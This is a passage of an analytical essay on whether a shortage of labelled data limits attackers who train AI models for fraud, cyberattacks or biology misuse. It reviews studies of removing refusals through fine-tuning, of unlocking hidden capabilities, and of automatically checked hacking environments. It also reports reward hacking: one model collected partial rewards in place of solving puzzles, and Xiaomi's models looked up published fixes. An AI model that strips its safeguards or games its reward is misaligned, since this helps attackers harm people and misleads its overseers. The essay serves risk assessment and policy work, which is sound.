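Training on successes alone was nearly enough in Xiong and colleagues' experiment but didn't help in Chaudhry's. One likely reason is how often they collected new attempts. Xiong and colleagues had the model try new problems in every round and trained it on its successes from that round. Chaudhry collected successes once, from the untrained model. When Chaudhry repeated the collection over three rounds, the model recovered 3.2 of the missing 10.9 percentage points, or about 30%. An attacker would have to run another campaign against real targets for each new round.

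Chaudhry's successes also came mostly from easy problems. Hard problems made up about a third of one training set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. On hard test problems, models trained only on successes scored 23–30%, no better than the untrained model's 29%. Models trained on failures as well scored 41–58%. An attacker's successes will have the same bias if most of them come from the most gullible people or the worst-defended computers.

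Training on successes alone can also make a model repetitive. Zhu and colleagues gave their models 256 tries at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. The untrained model solved 96.9%, while the model trained only on successes solved 91.2%. Xiong and colleagues saw the same loss of variety. Their successes-only method learned faster at first, but the method that used failures overtook it. Repetition may be a bigger problem for an attacker than for someone solving maths problems, since filters can learn to recognise similar messages.

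Most surprisingly, Zhu and colleagues found that training on failures alone worked about as well as anything else, with 75.7% of problems solved on the first try and 96.9% within 256 tries. This doesn't seem to hold generally. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. On a maths-trained model, successes and failures each helped alone, but less than both together. On a general model, training on successes led it to guess answers without working them out, and training on failures eventually produced garbled text.

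Some failures teach a model much more than others. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that, in multiple-choice tests, plausible wrong answers taught a model more than obvious ones. A scammer's equivalent of a plausible wrong answer is a conversation with someone who corresponds for days and then backs out. Herley counts such people as the main expense of the business, but their conversations may be the scammer's most useful training data. Failed attempts can also be worth imitating. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers improved a model substantially, leaving it only 5–10% behind one trained on correct solutions, because the wrong solutions contained many good steps.

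None of these methods escapes the need for a reasonable success rate. GRPO, which scores attempts in groups, learns as little from a group of successes as from a group of failures. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out, the remaining groups, which hold both outcomes, occur with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

A group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one success when the success rate is 10%, and a 1.6% chance when the rate is 0.1%. The attacker therefore needs about 20 attempts for each group with a success at the 10% rate and about 1,000 at the 0.1% rate.

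Hou had this problem with a model that solved 0.08% of its problems. A full training run of 6,400 groups of eight would have contained about 40 useful groups. With a different prompt the model started at 0.23%, and two otherwise identical training runs ended at 8.9% and 1.3%, because the results depended so much on which few answers happened to be right early on. To fix this, Hou put three worked examples in the prompt, which raised the success rate to 18.3% before any training and made about 80% of groups useful. The model could evidently do much of the arithmetic already and needed examples of what an answer looked like.

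### Training with no labels at all

A model can also generate its own labels. In majority voting, it answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. *TTRL* (2025) tested this method, and Wilson and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of one model's majority answers on a set of 500 maths problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for being confident in its answer.

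A model can improve when it is trained to agree with its own majority answers. Wilson and colleagues argue that the wrong majority answers err in unrelated ways, so their effects cancel across a large batch of problems, while the correct ones all push the model in a common direction. True labels still worked better in their experiment, raising majority-answer accuracy from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voting.

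The improvement doesn't last, either. He, Zuo and colleagues tested five label-free methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) and found that performance rose and then fell with nearly every setting. Even with its most stable settings, majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Two of the confidence rewards taught the model to repeat itself, and another taught it to give very short answers, because both are easy ways to appear certain.

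Voting strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. If each round of training doubled the odds of the majority answer, an answer that the model gave 40% of the time would rise to 57%, 73% and then 84%, whether or not it was right. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, it only became surer of its original answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) confirms that wrong majority answers make training by voting unstable. Training became stable when the researchers removed those answers, which they could do only because they knew the right ones.

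More problems make the collapse more likely. In experiments by He and colleagues, models stayed stable when trained on 128 problems or fewer and collapsed when trained on 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to habits that affect all answers alike, such as favouring a particular number. Every vote slightly strengthens such a habit, so it grows with the number of problems, while knowledge specific to one problem is strengthened only by that problem's votes. In that paper's experiments, models that were confident from the start never collapsed.

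Label-free training therefore suits tasks that a model already gets right most of the time, and it needs answers that can be compared. Two scam emails will almost never match in the way that two answers to a sum can. A fraudster could have a model vote on which email is more convincing, but the vote would reflect only the model's existing assumptions about people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a bias in the majority answer generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so the fraudster would need real replies to find out whether the model was wrong.

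## General-purpose models that spare attackers the training

An attacker who has no labels can still use a model that a laboratory trained with its own labels. Developers pay people to compare answers, and they build tasks that a program can mark. The finished model retains the abilities it gains from this training. An attacker can use these abilities by downloading an open-weight model or subscribing to a closed one, without seeing the labels. If these abilities are enough for an attack, premise 5 fails and the attacker's own shortage of labels makes no difference.

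AI laboratories can give models harmful skills without meaning to. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that a model trained to reason like a doctoral chemist will also understand explosives. Similarly, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Even so, the model learned from the labels that came with the security tasks.

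Z.ai, another Chinese company, deliberately trained its model GLM-5.3 to get better at finding security flaws by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

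A developer can also inherit a stronger model's training by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. Google describes a rise in attempts to copy its models this way in SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). Someone without labels can use a strong model's answers as the preselected good examples that imitation needs.

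### Unlocking an ability and adding one

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker may find that a model has the ability but won't use it. Removing the refusals takes far less data than teaching a skill the model never had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to measure how much a model learns from further training. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's prediction error on example $i$, in bits, just before it trains on that example, and let $L$ be its average error on new examples once training is over. Over $n$ examples, the model has absorbed

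$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

bits of information that carry over to new cases.

Suppose two models start with an error of 2 bits, the result of guessing among four options, and both finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. If the first reaches 0.1 after five examples, it has absorbed about 9.5 bits. If the second improves at an even pace, it has absorbed about 950 bits. The first model probably had the ability already and needed only a hint of what to do, whereas the second had to learn it. Both would have scored the same on a test before training, and Donoway and colleagues warn that a latent ability can look exactly like an absent one.

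Experiments show the same difference. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good examples were usually enough to restore an ability in models trained to hide it unless the prompt contained a password. It cautions that more examples may be needed when the model has less information about what a good answer looks like. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model was trained on the identifiers of medical terms. By the tenth pass through the data, it had finished learning those it partly knew at the start, but it was still learning the others on the twentieth.

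*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared safeguarding a model that has knowledge related to biological weapons with keeping that knowledge out of its training. It reports that further training can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, and often sooner. The researchers then trained models from scratch on data from which they had removed text about sensitive biology. These models still resisted relearning this material after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. The test covered factual knowledge, and the models could still use a fact when given a passage containing it. The attack used only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a well-funded attacker could afford thousands of times as much computing.

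The label shortage hardly hinders attackers from removing a model's refusals, because they can see at once whether the model has answered. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that current safeguards typically fail once someone can modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to make such modifications, but a determined attacker may have both.

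### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Unlocking a model helps an attacker only if the model's underlying ability is good enough. OpenAI examined this in August 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security. They assumed an attacker with strong technical staff, good reinforcement learning software and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could collect expert data but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

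The researchers first reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model had scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After the full biology training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

For the biology training, Wallace and colleagues combined public question sets with OpenAI's internal ones, including one on practical laboratory knowledge that they had built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They added data from OpenAI's work on web research. Early tests showed that gpt-oss trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

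They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The other open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
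| Mistakes in published procedures | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | worse | clearly better |
| Four outside tests, on average | about equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates gpt-oss's advantage, because the researchers gave only gpt-oss further training. But even without that training, gpt-oss was clearly better at troubleshooting unpublished procedures. On most tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without browsing. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, despite training data aimed at that weakness.

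The security training used 264 challenges from hacking competitions. Each challenge hides a secret string of characters, so a program can check whether the model has found it. The trained model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did better than both. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, rating four easy and one medium. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

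Other approaches did little better. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss imitate successful attempts by a predecessor of o3 and, separately, choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated what persistence alone could achieve. If $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, they modelled the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts as

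$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ allows for the fact that repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. If attempts were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. The researchers thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but a deterrent to anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The attacker also has to recognise which of the 367 attempts worked. In a competition the secret string settles that.

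### What the study implies about labels

None of the training sets that Wallace and colleagues list recorded the outcome of a real attack. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, and neither requires a record of which biological attacks have worked. This is evidence against premise 5, because an attacker who managed only those two steps would have gained most of the improvement.

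The study could also support the opposite conclusion. A well-equipped team with proxy labels got only modest gains, so perhaps it needed better labels. The researchers describe their data as fairly small and incomplete, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also say that collecting data for the most advanced capabilities takes careful work by experts.

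In computer security, better labels probably wouldn't have helped much, because most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. It had web access but didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. A private log of intrusions would be an inefficient way to teach general skills like time management, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in such skills.

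Biology is less clear, because the model remained weak at a task that depends on laboratory experience. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice can use an unlocked model but would struggle to write the labels that might improve it. People who can write those labels already know more biology and may need the model less. Novices are therefore the attackers most likely to gain from a specialised biology model but the least able to train one, unless someone else publishes the data.

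### A year of general progress

By July 2026, an open-weight model could sometimes do what gpt-oss could not, without further training by an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such work a month earlier, reached step 11 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished six and seven times out of ten.

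One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, it was deliberately built with a route through it, and the model started with access. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself under those conditions, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

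Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It was given 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and never got as far as running code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of them, but it solved none of the harder tasks, which involve finding flaws in real systems. Irregular attributes the remaining gap between Kimi K3 and closed models more to unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of security knowledge. Security training had failed to fix much the same weakness in gpt-oss,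 but laboratories have reduced it through general training.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, gives a more direct measure of how much security data matters. The company removed security-related data from the model's general training and reinforcement learning but kept ordinary coding tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot then tested the released version and a version trained with the security data on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

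Removing the security training data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of a model's skill at exploiting software therefore seems to come from practice at other tasks. The comparison doesn't show how a model with no security training would perform, because Kimi K3 had already learned some security before Moonshot removed the data.

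These scores also come from an easier test than the government one. Maier explains that the model received the source code and a short hint and had three attempts at each task. Although both tests required running code of the attacker's choice, Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but fully exploited none of the 41 browser flaws. The 81% is useful for comparing Moonshot's models with each other, but it is weak evidence of how often an attack on a real target would succeed.

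The effect of removing biology text from training data has varied. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this made the model worse at biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed such text much more thoroughly, discarding 8–9% of all documents, and their models lost most of the knowledge. The ability to exploit software may be harder to remove than biological facts because it draws on general programming skill, which developers want to keep.

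An attacker could also download a different model. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. One developer's restraint therefore limits attackers only to the extent that other developers show the same restraint.

General progress also makes an attacker's own labels less useful. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 14 weeks after Kimi K3. A group that had spent those weeks collecting data to specialise Kimi K3 would have had to raise the model's score from 33% to more than 81% to do better than waiting. According to The Decoder, the UK institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Specialisation can still help if the attacker's data contains something that general training doesn't supply, such as how a particular bank's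 filters respond. The attacker could then use the same data to specialise the newer model.

### What criminals use

Threat reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe criminals using models that other people built. Sellers of one underground product, Xanthorox, advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware and phishing messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google concluded it was "not a custom AI" and ran on several third-party and commercial products. Google says such services rely on commercial models with bypassed safeguards and on open-source software that connects models to other tools. Some malware requests code directly from Google's Gemini instead of going through a seller.

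FraudGPT went on sale in mid-2023 for a few hundred dollars a month. The security company Rapid7 reports that the product family has since changed from standalone models to simple wrappers around legitimate companies' services. Most buyers use it to speed up ordinary fraud, such as by designing fake login pages and drafting messages. If a specialised criminal model had been much better at this work, sellers would have had a strong reason to keep it. The change suggests that general models had become good enough, or that running a separate model cost more than it was worth.

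Tools that wrap existing models have a sizable market. Google found that the underground trade in AI tools matured in 2025 and made attacks easier for less skilled attackers. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments with generative models to industrial-scale use. Some attackers have also used software that no provider can switch off. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

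These cases show attackers doing harm without training models, but they don't rule out that others train their own. Google can inspect products that criminals advertise and watch accounts that use its services. A criminal group or intelligence agency that trained an open-weight model on its own machines would not need to advertise a product or use Google's services. The reports are therefore stronger evidence about the commercial market than about states, which are the attackers most likely to have the staff and money that OpenAI assumed.

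## Training environments that check the result automatically

A state or large criminal group that wanted to train its own model would still need labels, but in computer security it could produce them itself. It could have a model attack vulnerable software on its own machines, then use a program to check whether the software crashed or whether the model recovered a secret that only a successful intruder could read. The check is fast, takes little computing power, and can be repeated millions of times without becoming less reliable, all without attacking anyone else's systems.

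*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* names three sources of useful data for AI in computer security: normal operations, directed experiments and self-play, in which AI systems improve by practising against each other. Only normal operations involve a real target. An attacker with a good training environment can choose tasks that its model already solves some of the time, see every failure and be fairly sure of every success. Computer security is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that attackers are short of labels, provided that a model trained in such an environment can also attack networks outside it.

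### Puzzles and practice machines

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) uses a training environment that generates cryptography puzzles. Each puzzle hides a random string behind a weak or badly used cipher, and the model has to recover it. The program chose the string, so it can check every answer. It covers 50 types of puzzle, and the researchers generated 5,000 for training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, for about 250 steps on a single graphics processor.

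The share of unseen easy puzzles that the model solved at least once in eight tries rose from 35% to 88%. These percentages would correspond to 6 and 15 puzzles out of 17, so the test was small. The model also improved on picoCTF, a public set of 120 hacking problems that includes web security and forensics.

Muzsai and colleagues had an unlimited supply of puzzles, but they trained only on easy ones because the model rarely solved the harder ones. They had also offered smaller rewards for a correctly formatted answer, a valid request to run code, and code that ran without errors. These totaled 0.8, compared with 1 for the right answer. On hard puzzles, the model learned to collect the smaller rewards instead of working toward a solution.

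*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to a real intrusion. The model starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine and has to gain full control of the machine, as intruders often must after first getting in. Each machine holds a random secret that only its administrator can read, so a program can check whether the model succeeded. The researchers generated practice machines with ten kinds of well-known weakness, varying details such as passwords and file locations, and kept the specific details of the final test out of the training data.

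The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, to imitate 2,000 successful solutions by a much larger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The final test had 12 scenarios, with ten runs of each and a limit of 20 rounds, where a round is one response from the model and the commands it issues. The success rate rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after imitation and to 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7, a leading closed model from Anthropic, succeeded in all 120 runs. With a limit of five rounds, the small model succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Claude in 66.7%. Training the small model cost about $121 in computing.

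All eight of the small model's failures came in the ten runs of one scenario, which required breaking out of a container (software that isolates a program from the rest of the machine). The researchers had deliberately withheld only this kind of weakness from training. Ten of the other 11 scenarios used kinds of weakness the model had practised, and the untrained model could already solve the remaining one. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. If five of the 12 had been as unfamiliar as the container scenario and the model had done as badly on each, it would have scored 67%.

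The result is also weaker evidence for specialised training than it appears from the scores, because the training didn't produce an ability that open-weight models lacked. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, solved 99.2% of the runs. An attacker might still value the small model because it cost less than half as much per success and could run on one consumer graphics card, whereas DeepSeek's weights take up about 20 times as much memory.

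### When a crash is the wrong crash

Both experiments used problems that the researchers generated. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, a Chinese technology company, trained its latest models on flaws in real software. The flaws were tens of thousands of cases, confirmed by hand, from OSS-Fuzz, a public project that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them malformed input. The model received a program and a description of one flaw, and had to produce an input that triggered it.

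A computer can easily detect a crash, but complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, and a model that causes a different crash from the one described hasn't done the task. One existing check runs the input on the program before and after the developers fixed the flaw, and accepts it if only the old version crashes. This rejects correct answers when the fix was incomplete, and other changes between the two versions can also alter the verdict. A language model could also judge the result, but it may give different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi instead compared the type of error and its location in the code with the original bug report, and accepted the answer only if both matched.

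Xiaomi's check always returns the same result for the same answer and needs almost no resources to run. It could still reject a correct answer if one flaw can crash the program in several places. This error would recur whenever the model tried the same approach, so it would do more damage than a random one.

Xiaomi tested the larger of its two new models, Pro, against the previous version and other companies' models. The table gives the scores out of 100.

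| Test | Skill | Previous Pro model | New Pro model | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 40.0 | 94.0 | not given |
| SEC Bench Pro | Triggering more complex flaws | 17.7 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards taking control | 16.6 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | Building a working attack | 0.2 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

The model improved most on the skill it had practised, although Xiaomi also corrected faulty tasks in CyberGym before using it. Most attacks require more than triggering a flaw. The smaller new model, Flash, scored 95.1 on CyberGym, slightly higher than Pro, but only 6.0 on ExploitGym, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. Security tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning, which cost $2.6 million for Pro, so practice at programming and other tasks probably accounts for some of the improvement.

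A program can mark attempts to build attacks, even though models score lower on them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ExploitBench divides the attack on each of 41 browser flaws into 16 stages and checks every stage automatically. If developers used such a scheme in training, a model could earn partial credit long before its first complete success, so the rarity of complete successes would be less of an obstacle.

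Models can also earn a reward without doing the task. In Xiaomi's programming exercises, some models looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. The company had another AI agent search the environments for loopholes, and closed them until the agent found no more. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts during training. A developer who skipped this work could end up with a model that scored very well but had mainly learned to look up answers.

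### A failed attempt

Training can fail even when the check is reliable. *How NOT to Train an Offensive Security AI Agent* (2026) is a first-person account by an independent developer who had built 100 web-security tasks, each with a hidden string that proves success. The developer first tried reinforcement learning but abandoned it, unsure whether the code was correct. The developer then collected the model's solutions and trained it to imitate them. According to the developer's site, TarantuLabs, a week of this training never improved the 14-billion-parameter model. The final version solved two of 19 test tasks, while the model had solved three before the training.

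A difference of one task could easily be chance, but there was no sign of progress. The developer blamed badly prepared data and too few solutions, and warned that "450 solves on 2 labs is not abundance". Hundreds of successful attempts can teach a model little if they all solve the same two tasks. Although the labels were reliable and nearly free, the developer still had too few varied successes. It stopped because of the cost and concluded that the experiment had failed, but did not conclude that the idea was wrong.

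Muzsai and colleagues avoided this problem with a program that generated thousands of different puzzles, and Normann and colleagues had a stronger model for theirs to imitate. A state could probably do both, so the failed attempt is better evidence about what a novice with a small budget can do than about what a state can do.

### From test networks to real ones

The simulation gap is the loss in performance when a system trained in a simulator is used in the real world. Much of the evidence comes from research on automated defence. A simulator calculates what each action would do, while an emulator runs real software on virtual machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites an experiment with CybORG, a widely used training environment that has both. Agents trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulator. An attacker who had to guess the layout of somebody else's network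 would probably do worse.

Researchers still use simulators because realistic networks are slow. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that its developers had built an emulated network, but carrying out actions and collecting data on it took too long for reinforcement learning. They decided to train agents in a simulator and then test them on the emulated network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) follows the same plan, with both attackers and ordinary users active during the test. Normann and colleagues could avoid a simulator because a single Linux machine is quick to reset for each attempt, while a whole company network would take much longer.

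*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between training environments and real networks into differences in the machines and differences in the people who use or attack them. Virtual machines can reproduce the machines closely, but people are harder to imitate. A defending agent that trains without ordinary users may learn to stop attacks by disrupting everyone's work.

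Defenders are the most important people missing from an attacking model's training environment. The test network that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts had none. Normann and colleagues gave their model a reward of +1 for gaining control and −1 for failing, with a small bonus for speed and a small penalty for malformed commands. They included no penalty for being noticed.

This omission can reverse the ranking of two strategies. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and after each failure the defenders notice and shut the attacker out with probability $q$. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these things happens succeeds with probability

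$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

A noisy strategy with $p = 0.10$ and $q = 0.50$ succeeds about 18% of the time, while a quieter one with $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.05$ succeeds about 51% of the time. Training in an environment without defenders would favour the noisy strategy because it succeeds twice as often per attempt.

Normann and colleagues saw a related problem when they added a bonus for using fewer rounds to the reward. The model often tried familiar attacks before seeing any evidence that they would work. Its success rate on unseen practice machines fell from a peak of 90% to 75% by the end of training, though it still did well on the training machines. On a real network, those unnecessary attempts might also alert the defenders.

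Environments can include defenders. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) uses CAGE 4, a simulated company network in which defenders restore compromised machines, isolate parts of the network and set up decoys. But the builder of such an environment has to choose $q$, and a model trained on a poor guess will learn the wrong strategy. Defenders know more than attackers about what defenders notice. An intruder who loses access may not learn whether the cause was an alarm, a routine update or an alert employee. The environment can check the technical result perfectly, but its builder still faces the problem of unexplained failures when choosing $q$.

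Tests of existing models also suggest that clean exercises overstate what models can do. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that leading models scored about 70% on security questions but 20–40% in multi-step contests against an opponent. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that three models did very well on directed tasks but less well in more realistic settings with less direction. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute says it moved from hacking puzzles to larger test networks because of the puzzles' limits. These results are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

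### What counts as a successful defence

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests between AI agents on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking practice. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to attack the other's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The contests produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

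The defending agents fixed at least one flaw 25 times (54.3%), significantly more often than the attacking agents broke in (13 times, or 28.3%). But a company also needs its website to stay online. When the researchers also required every service to stay fully available, the number of successful defences fell to 11 (23.9%). When they further required that nobody had broken in, it fell to seven (15.2%). Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

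The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, which interrupted services. A model rewarded for every fix would have no reason to avoid such changes. The checks in this contest were automatic or came from logs, but the choice of what to check changed the conclusion. Attackers face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to count breaking in as success or to also require that the model stay hidden and find something valuable.

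The contests don't establish that attack and defence are equally easy. With only 46 attempts on each side, the true success rate for attack could be anywhere from about 14 percentage points below to about 22 points above the rate for defence that kept services running. The defenders started with administrator access, whereas the attackers had only a network address, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Even with detailed logs, Balassone and colleagues couldn't always tell why an attack had failed. The agent might have missed the flaw, made a mistake, met a successful defence or done nothing.

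### Who publishes environments, and whether they should

Companies now sell these environments. Turing, which supplies AI developers, advertises 50 security tasks for training and testing models, with 30 more each week. It sets the difficulty so that leading models solve at most a quarter of them within four tries. The security company SpecterOps rents out whole test networks (*Cyber Ranges for AI*), and the UK AI Security Institute credits it with designing and building networks for the institute's research.

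Others release theirs for free. Muzsai and colleagues published their puzzles and training code, and Normann and colleagues published their code, data and trained models. The UK government's public catalogue of AI tests includes the developer's original 100 web tasks (Inspect Evals, *TarantuBench*). After the failed experiment, the developer released 10,000 AI-generated web applications, each with a single flaw, in about 2,400 distinct configurations (*ten thousand cyber labs for training and eval*). The developer acknowledges that the applications don't simulate real-world security, and couldn't afford to test whether training on them helps with anything else.

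The case for restricting such releases is that an environment gives attackers a lasting supply of labels. If somebody publishes a single software flaw, the maker can fix it, and the information then loses much of its value. But a model that has practised on thousands of old flaws may still be good at finding new ones after those are fixed.

Xiaomi published about 1,000 of its security tasks, the program that checks them and a 9-billion-parameter model. Before Xiaomi's training, the model solved 5.7% of the test tasks. It solved 31.3% after imitating the larger MiMo models' work, and 47.0% after practising on the published tasks. The test tasks closely resembled the training tasks, so the model may have improved less at other kinds of attack. Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but anyone who downloads Kimi can now train it on Xiaomi's tasks.

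Defenders reply that they need the same skills. Normann and colleagues acknowledge that their model could be misused, but they restricted it to documented weaknesses and argue that publication lets others verify the results and study defences. They add that many organisations can't send sensitive details of their systems to an outside AI provider, so they need a model they can run themselves. Balassone and colleagues urge defenders to adopt open-source AI tools, although two of the seven researchers work for the company that develops the tool they tested. The developer of the 10,000 applications would withhold previously unknown flaws and the code that exploits them, but believes that security tools generally do more good when attackers and defenders both have them.

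Good evidence shows that capable models help defenders. Normann and colleagues cite Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which went from fixing 20–30 security flaws a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, mostly because of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute had models search a copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and in two weeks it found and fixed several real problems. It could do this because it had a faithful copy of the system, which an outside attacker would usually lack.

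However, neither example required anyone to publish a training environment. Large organisations could buy access from a company that checks its customers, but independent researchers and small firms would find this harder. Restricting simple puzzles and collections of old bugs would probably achieve little now, because thousands are already public and models can generate more. There is a much stronger case for restricting environments that reproduce how particular defenders detect and respond to intruders, since attackers can't produce that information on their own machines.

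## Simulated and paid people in place of victims

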